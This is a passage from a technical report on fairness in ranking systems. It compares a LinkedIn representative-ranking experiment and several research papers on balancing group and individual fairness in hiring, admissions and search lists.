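| Average skew for the most under-represented gender, top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | – | within 1%, not significant |
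| Messages accepted by candidates | – | within 1%, not significant |

Skew is the natural logarithm of a gender's share of the list divided by its share of the qualified candidates. A skew of −0.259 means that the gender has about 77% of the places it would have if the list matched the qualified candidates, and a skew of −0.011 means that it has about 99%. If a gender made up 40% of the qualified candidates, its places in the top 100 would typically rise from about 31 to nearly 40. LinkedIn then introduced the representative lists for all recruiters worldwide.

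This is strong evidence that a group constraint can have a very small effect on real users. It also fits the theory. The algorithm only had to replace about nine candidates in a hundred, and it replaced them with the best available candidates of the other gender, who were probably almost as suitable because LinkedIn's pool is so large. Equal exposure for every qualified candidate would have required much larger changes, moving people from the bottom of the list to the top, and the experiment does not show how much recruiters would lose from that.

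Even for the group constraint, the number of messages is an imperfect measure of recruiters' utility. A recruiter may write to the same number of people whether the list is excellent or merely good. The ordinary ranking aimed to maximise the chance of a successful hire, but the published results go no further than accepted messages. Companies are also more likely to introduce and publicise a fair ranking if it did no visible harm, so published experiments may understate how much fairness usually reduces users' utility.

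*The Price of Isolation* (2026) describes a later experiment that shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It deals with interference between the two versions being tested, which also affects the LinkedIn test. There, the same candidates appear to both halves of the recruiters, so a woman who gets more messages from one half may have less time to answer the other. A platform can avoid this by dividing its creators as well as its viewers between the two versions, but each viewer then has fewer creators to choose from.

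To measure that loss, a platform limited 10% of its viewers to 10% of its creators for two months and compared them with another 10% of viewers, who had 70% of the creators available. The restriction applied to new and little-explored posts. Brief views of these posts hardly changed, while the number watched or read to the end fell the most, so counting only brief views would have shown almost no loss to viewers.

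## Ranking candidates: when individual and group claims conflict

An applicant who objects to a hiring list usually objects because a less qualified person ranked higher, and rarely wants the same exposure as everyone else. This is a claim to the place that one's merit has earned. It concerns only the order of the list, so it differs from claims to equal exposure or to exposure in proportion to merit.

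The sorted list gives every applicant the place they earned. It is also the best list for employers, so honouring this individual claim takes nothing away from them. A group-level constraint that the sorted list breaks makes the ranking less useful to employers and moves some applicants below the place they earned. This reverses the order that holds for equality, where the individual requirement reduces the ranking's value to users at least as much as the group requirement does. The subset argument behind that order does not apply here, because the group rule forbids the list that satisfies the individual claim.

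*Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2021) gives an example with four men and four women. For every k from 3 up, the group rule requires the top k places to include at least k/2 men and k/2 women, rounded down. The sorted list breaks this rule because its top five include only one woman.

| Candidate | Relevance | Place by merit | Place in the best list under the group rule |
|---|---|---|---|
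| M1 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |
| M2 | 0.93 | 2 | 2 |
| W1 | 0.89 | 3 | 3 |
| M3 | 0.81 | 4 | 5 |
| M4 | 0.73 | 5 | 7 |
| W2 | 0.72 | 6 | 4 |
| W3 | 0.64 | 7 | 6 |
| W4 | 0.62 | 8 | 8 |

With the usual logarithmic position weights, employers lose 0.2% of their utility under the group rule. Under the individual requirement, they lose nothing if each candidate is entitled to the place earned by merit, but 5.5% if all eight are entitled to equal exposure.

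M3 and M4 might accept the group rule and still feel wronged. They alone are worse off because of it, and M3 would do better in other lists that satisfy the rule.

### Sharing the loss by lottery

García-Soriano and Bonchi address this complaint. They measure a candidate's gain or loss as the place by merit minus the actual place, so M4, ranked two places lower than merit would give, has −2. They then look for the ranking that makes the largest loss as small as possible while obeying the group rule.

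No single list can keep everyone's loss below two places. The top six must include three women, which leaves room for only three men, so the last man comes seventh at best. Of the men, M4 would lose the least by coming seventh, and he would still lose two places.

A lottery can do better. The four men's places add up to 12 in the sorted list and 15 under the group rule, so the men lose three places between them. A single list has to hand out these losses in whole places, but a lottery can divide them equally, at 0.75 each. García-Soriano and Bonchi do this with a mixture of four lists, all of which obey the group rule. M4 comes seventh in 75% of draws, fifth in 6% and first in 19%, for an average place of 5.75. W1 always comes third, and each of the other women gains one place on average. (One of the four lists appears to have its last two candidates the wrong way round in the paper, and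 these figures use the corrected order.)

This lottery lowers employers' utility by 1.6%, compared with 0.2% for the best single list. García-Soriano and Bonchi did not choose it for its utility, and another lottery with the same average places would lose somewhat less. But we should expect some extra loss, because the lottery has to protect individuals as well as satisfy the group rule.

The general method applies max-min fairness to the candidates' average gains and losses. It repeatedly gives more weight to the candidates whom the current lottery treats worst, finds the best valid list for those weights, and adds that list to the lottery. García-Soriano and Bonchi proved that an exact version runs in a reasonable time even though there are astronomically many valid lists. In the resulting lottery, a better-qualified candidate never has a worse average place than a less qualified one in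 the same group. With two groups, the lottery's generalised Lorenz curve of candidates' gains and losses also lies on or above that of every other valid lottery.

They tested an approximate version on two sets of exam scores. The first contains the 1,000 highest-scoring men and the 1,000 highest-scoring women in the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, where only four women reached the top 100. The second contains the 1,000 highest scorers on the admission test for US public law schools, 362 of them women. The group rule required a minimum share of women at every point in the list, allowing a shortfall of about one place.

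| Data | Minimum share of women | Largest loss of places, best single list | Largest average loss of places, lottery | Utility lost by using the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering exam | 10% | 44 | 27 | 0.3% |
| Engineering exam | 20% | 180 | 96 | 0.7% |
| Engineering exam | 30% | 358 | 186 | 0.9% |
| Law schools | 10% | 1 | 0.9 | under 0.01% |
| Law schools | 20% | 2 | 1.0 | under 0.01% |
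| Law schools | 30% | 10 | 5.5 | under 0.01% |

The lottery roughly halved the worst-treated candidate's loss in most cases. The single list it is compared with is the best one for users under the group rule, so the last column shows how much more utility users lose when individual protection is added to that rule. García-Soriano and Bonchi call this loss negligible. On the engineering data, though, it is larger than the loss from tightening the group rule, since raising the minimum share from 10% to 30% lowered the single list's utility by only 0.4%. The law-school figures are tiny partly because top scorers on that test probably differ by only a few points, so almost no reordering could lower utility much.

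A lottery suits a job site, where many recruiters run the same search. García-Soriano and Bonchi also recommend it for one-time decisions, such as university admissions, because it makes the procedure fair even if the outcome is not. A university could publish the lists and their probabilities in advance, then hold the draw in public.

### How far a candidate can fall

Counting places treats a fall from 1st to 21st like a fall from 900th to 920th, although the fall from 1st matters far more to the candidate. Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2020) use a ratio instead in *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking*. A ranking has an underranking of γ if nobody's place is more than γ times their place by merit. In the best single list for the eight candidates, M4 falls from fifth to seventh, so the underranking is 1.4.

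By this measure the lottery does worse than the single list. M2, who is second by merit, comes fifth in 44% of draws, a ratio of 2.5, and M1 comes second in most of the others, a ratio of 2. The lottery evens out the men's losses on average, but in every draw somebody fares worse than anyone does in the single list. An applicant who applies only once might therefore reasonably prefer the single list.

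Gorantla and colleagues proved how large underranking must be in the worst case. If at least 30% of every ten places must go to women and the best n candidates are all men, men can fill at most seven of every ten places. The n men then need n/0.7 places, and the last of them falls to at least 1.43 times his place by merit. In general, if a group can hold at most a share s of each block of places, no algorithm can guarantee underranking below 1/s. A rule of half men and half women can therefore push somebody down to twice their merit place.

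They also give an algorithm that never exceeds this limit. For blocks of ten places and a minimum of three women, it works like this:

1. Put the seven best candidates, whatever their gender, in places 1 to 7, the next seven in places 11 to 17, and so on.
2. Go down the list and fill each empty place with the nearest candidate below who helps to meet the minimum for women. Once a block has three women, take the nearest candidate of either gender.
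3. Close any gaps that remain near the end.

Only the first step moves anyone down, and never past 10/7 times their rank by merit. This limit also gives users some protection, because at least seven of the ten best candidates stay in the top ten.

High user utility does not guarantee low underranking, however. Gorantla and colleagues compared algorithms on credit scores for 1,000 Germans and on risk scores for nearly 7,000 US defendants from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Underranking got worse as they raised the minimum share of the protected group. When the protected group was African American defendants, an earlier algorithm that maximises utility under a group rule had almost the same NDCG and representation as theirs but much worse underranking. A comparison based only on user utility can therefore miss that one ranking pushes particular people much further down than another.

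### Obeying both rules in every draw

Lotteries create a problem for group rules too. If half the lists on a job site show ten men and the other half show ten women, the site satisfies a rule about averages, but no recruiter sees a balanced list. Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair*, point out that lotteries with the right average typically miss the target in the top k places by about √k candidates, or about three in a top ten. An employer legally required to show balanced lists could not accept such misses.

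The method combines a group rule that every list must satisfy with an individual rule that gives each candidate a minimum chance of appearing on each page of results. In the experiments, this minimum is proportional to the chance that the candidate's true merit would put them on that page, given how uncertain the scores are. Two candidates with nearly the same score therefore have nearly the same chance of making the first page.

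The method has four steps:

1. Find the probabilities of each candidate in each place that give users the most utility while satisfying both rules on average.
2. Add up each candidate's probabilities within a page, which leaves only the chance of appearing on that page.
3. Split these chances into a mixture of assignments of candidates to pages, each of which obeys the group rule exactly.
4. Draw one assignment, and sort the candidates on each page by score.

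Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues work with pages because of the third step. They show that such a mixture always exists for assignments to pages but may not exist for complete rankings.

In exchange, the method may not find the lottery that is best for users. With logarithmic weights, the lottery it finds has at least 81% of the highest utility possible under both rules if pages have two places, 71% for three and 64% for four. The same formula gives 45% for ten. These guarantees cover cases where a few candidates are vastly better than the rest. If the best candidate's score is at most 10% above the worst one's, the guarantee for pages of ten rises to 90%.

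The measured losses were much smaller. On artificial data, image search results and chess players' ratings, the method always satisfied both rules, and its utility was at most 6% lower than that of other methods given the same constraints. None of the other methods always satisfied both rules. One based only on groups came close to the worst possible score on the individual rule, and a lottery based only on individuals broke the group rule in almost every draw. The 6% is therefore the extra loss from always satisfying both rules, and doesn't include what users lose when a website replaces the sorted list with any fair one.

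### When the scores say less about one group

So far this report has treated the sorted list as the order of merit, but a website's estimates of merit may be more informative for one group than for another. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2024) describes a college with 12,000 applicants for 500 places. A model estimates each applicant's chance of being qualified, and staff then review applicants in order until the class is full.

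| Group | Applicants | Estimated chance of being qualified | Expected number qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, rated high | 1,000 | 0.9 | 900 |
| Majority, rated low | 9,000 | 0.01 | 90 |
| Minority | 2,000 | 0.1 | 200 |

The model's predictions are right on average for every row, but it has too little data to distinguish between minority applicants. Staff who follow the sorted list fill all 500 places from the first row. About half of the qualified majority applicants get in, and none of the 200 qualified minority applicants do.

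A qualified minority applicant has the same merit as a qualified majority applicant but no chance of a place, so the sorted list is unfair to individuals as well as to the group. Correcting this gap therefore creates no conflict between the group's claim and the claims of individuals.

Rastogi and Joachims propose ranking applicants so that, at every point in the list, the same share of each group's expected qualified applicants has appeared. To fill 500 places this way, the college would admit about 416 majority and 84 minority applicants, or 42% of the qualified people in each group. Staff would have to review about 1,300 applications instead of 556, because only one in ten minority applicants is qualified. The college's loss is this extra work, which results from poor information about the minority. Reviewing more minority applicants also produces data that could reduce the problem in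 later years.

In a smaller example, a medical trial needs eligible patients from two groups. Each group is expected to have four eligible patients, but only one group has detailed test results. The top four places contain 3.3 eligible patients on average when patients are sorted by their probability of being eligible, 3.2 when each group gets places in proportion to its size, and 3.0 under the rule of equal shares. Compared with sorting by probability, proportional places reduce the number of eligible patients by about 3%, and equal shares reduce it by about 9%.

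Even when groups receive equal shares, some qualified individuals are left out. All of the majority's places at the college still go to applicants rated 0.9, so the 90 qualified people among those rated 0.01 have no chance of a place. Helping them would mean reviewing about a hundred applications for each qualified person found.

### Whether the conflict is real

Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of fairness do not conflict in principle and that the apparent conflict comes from applying fairness measures bluntly. An organisation has to decide why the groups' scores differ before it chooses a measure.

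His main example is college admissions. Suppose the admissions panel concludes that applicants from group A score 100 points lower on the SAT, a US admission test, because they face more adversity. The panel can act on this judgement with either a group rule that equalises admission rates or an individual rule that treats an applicant from A with 1,500 points as similar to one from B with 1,600, an adjustment that Dwork and colleagues had already suggested. If the panel instead believed that the gap came from applicants' own choices, it would not have this reason to use either rule.

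Binns also considers the objection that people deserve to be judged as individuals, not as members of groups. He replies that individual fairness measures don't achieve this either, since they give the same outcome to everyone with the same recorded features.

To apply his argument to the list of eight candidates, suppose the employer decides that the scores understate each woman's relevance by 0.10. Sorting by the corrected scores gives W1, M1, M2, W2, M3, W3, M4, W4. This order already obeys the group rule, so nobody falls below their corrected place and employers lose nothing. Measured by the corrected scores, the original list gives employers 0.5% less than the best possible. The same group rule can therefore look like a loss or a gain, depending on which scores the employer accepts.

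Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, ask when group and individual fairness can both hold for given predicted scores, such as students' expected grades. They do not study rankings. Their group requirement is that scores have the same distribution in every group. Giving people at the same percentile of their own groups the average of their scores achieves this with the smallest squared changes.

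For the eight candidates, this gives M1 and W1 a score of 0.93 each, M2 and W2 0.825, M3 and W3 0.725, and M4 and W4 0.675. Ranking these tied pairs with random tie-breaks would give employers 1.1% less value, measured by the original scores. The adjustment also separates two candidates who were almost level, lowering M4 from 0.73 to 0.675 and raising W2 from 0.72 to 0.825.

Whether this counts as unfair to M4 depends on how strict the individual rule is. Under the strict version, which follows Dwork and colleagues, the gap between two people's outcomes may not exceed a fixed multiple of the gap between their original scores. People with identical scores must then get identical outcomes, but the correction treats them differently if they belong to different groups. Xu and Strohmer proved that, unless the groups' scores already match, the best correction breaks this rule whatever the multiple.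 They also proved that any partial correction along the best path towards it breaks the rule. Adding random noise that averages zero does not help.

A looser version says only that people whose scores differ by less than ε must get outcomes that differ by less than δ. If the correction changes nobody's score by more than L, two such people can end up at most ε + 2L apart. The two requirements are therefore compatible whenever

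L ≤ (δ − ε) / 2

The largest change among the eight candidates is 0.105. With ε at 0.02, full group equality is compatible with the individual rule if δ is at least 0.23. If δ is only 0.125, the guarantee covers moving each candidate halfway to group equality.

Within the range where the individual rule and equality between groups are guaranteed to be compatible, the best correction for groups already satisfies the individual rule, so adding that rule causes no further loss. Under the strict rule, the best correction for groups is never available, and a decision-maker who insists on both kinds of equality has to give up accuracy, equality between groups or some of each.

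This can require a large tolerance. For a simple model of law students' grades, tested on the records of 20,454 students, the guarantee of complete equality allows students with nearly identical predictions to end up about 1.9 points apart in predicted grade average. Xu and Strohmer used an upper estimate of the largest change, so a smaller tolerance might be enough.

They also observe that the best correction treats similar people alike if "similar" means having the same position within one's own group. M4 and W4, each the fourth in their group, get the same score. This comes close to Binns's view, because the conflict in the theorem arises only if the decision-maker compares raw scores across groups, and Binns wants to settle first whether to compare them that way.
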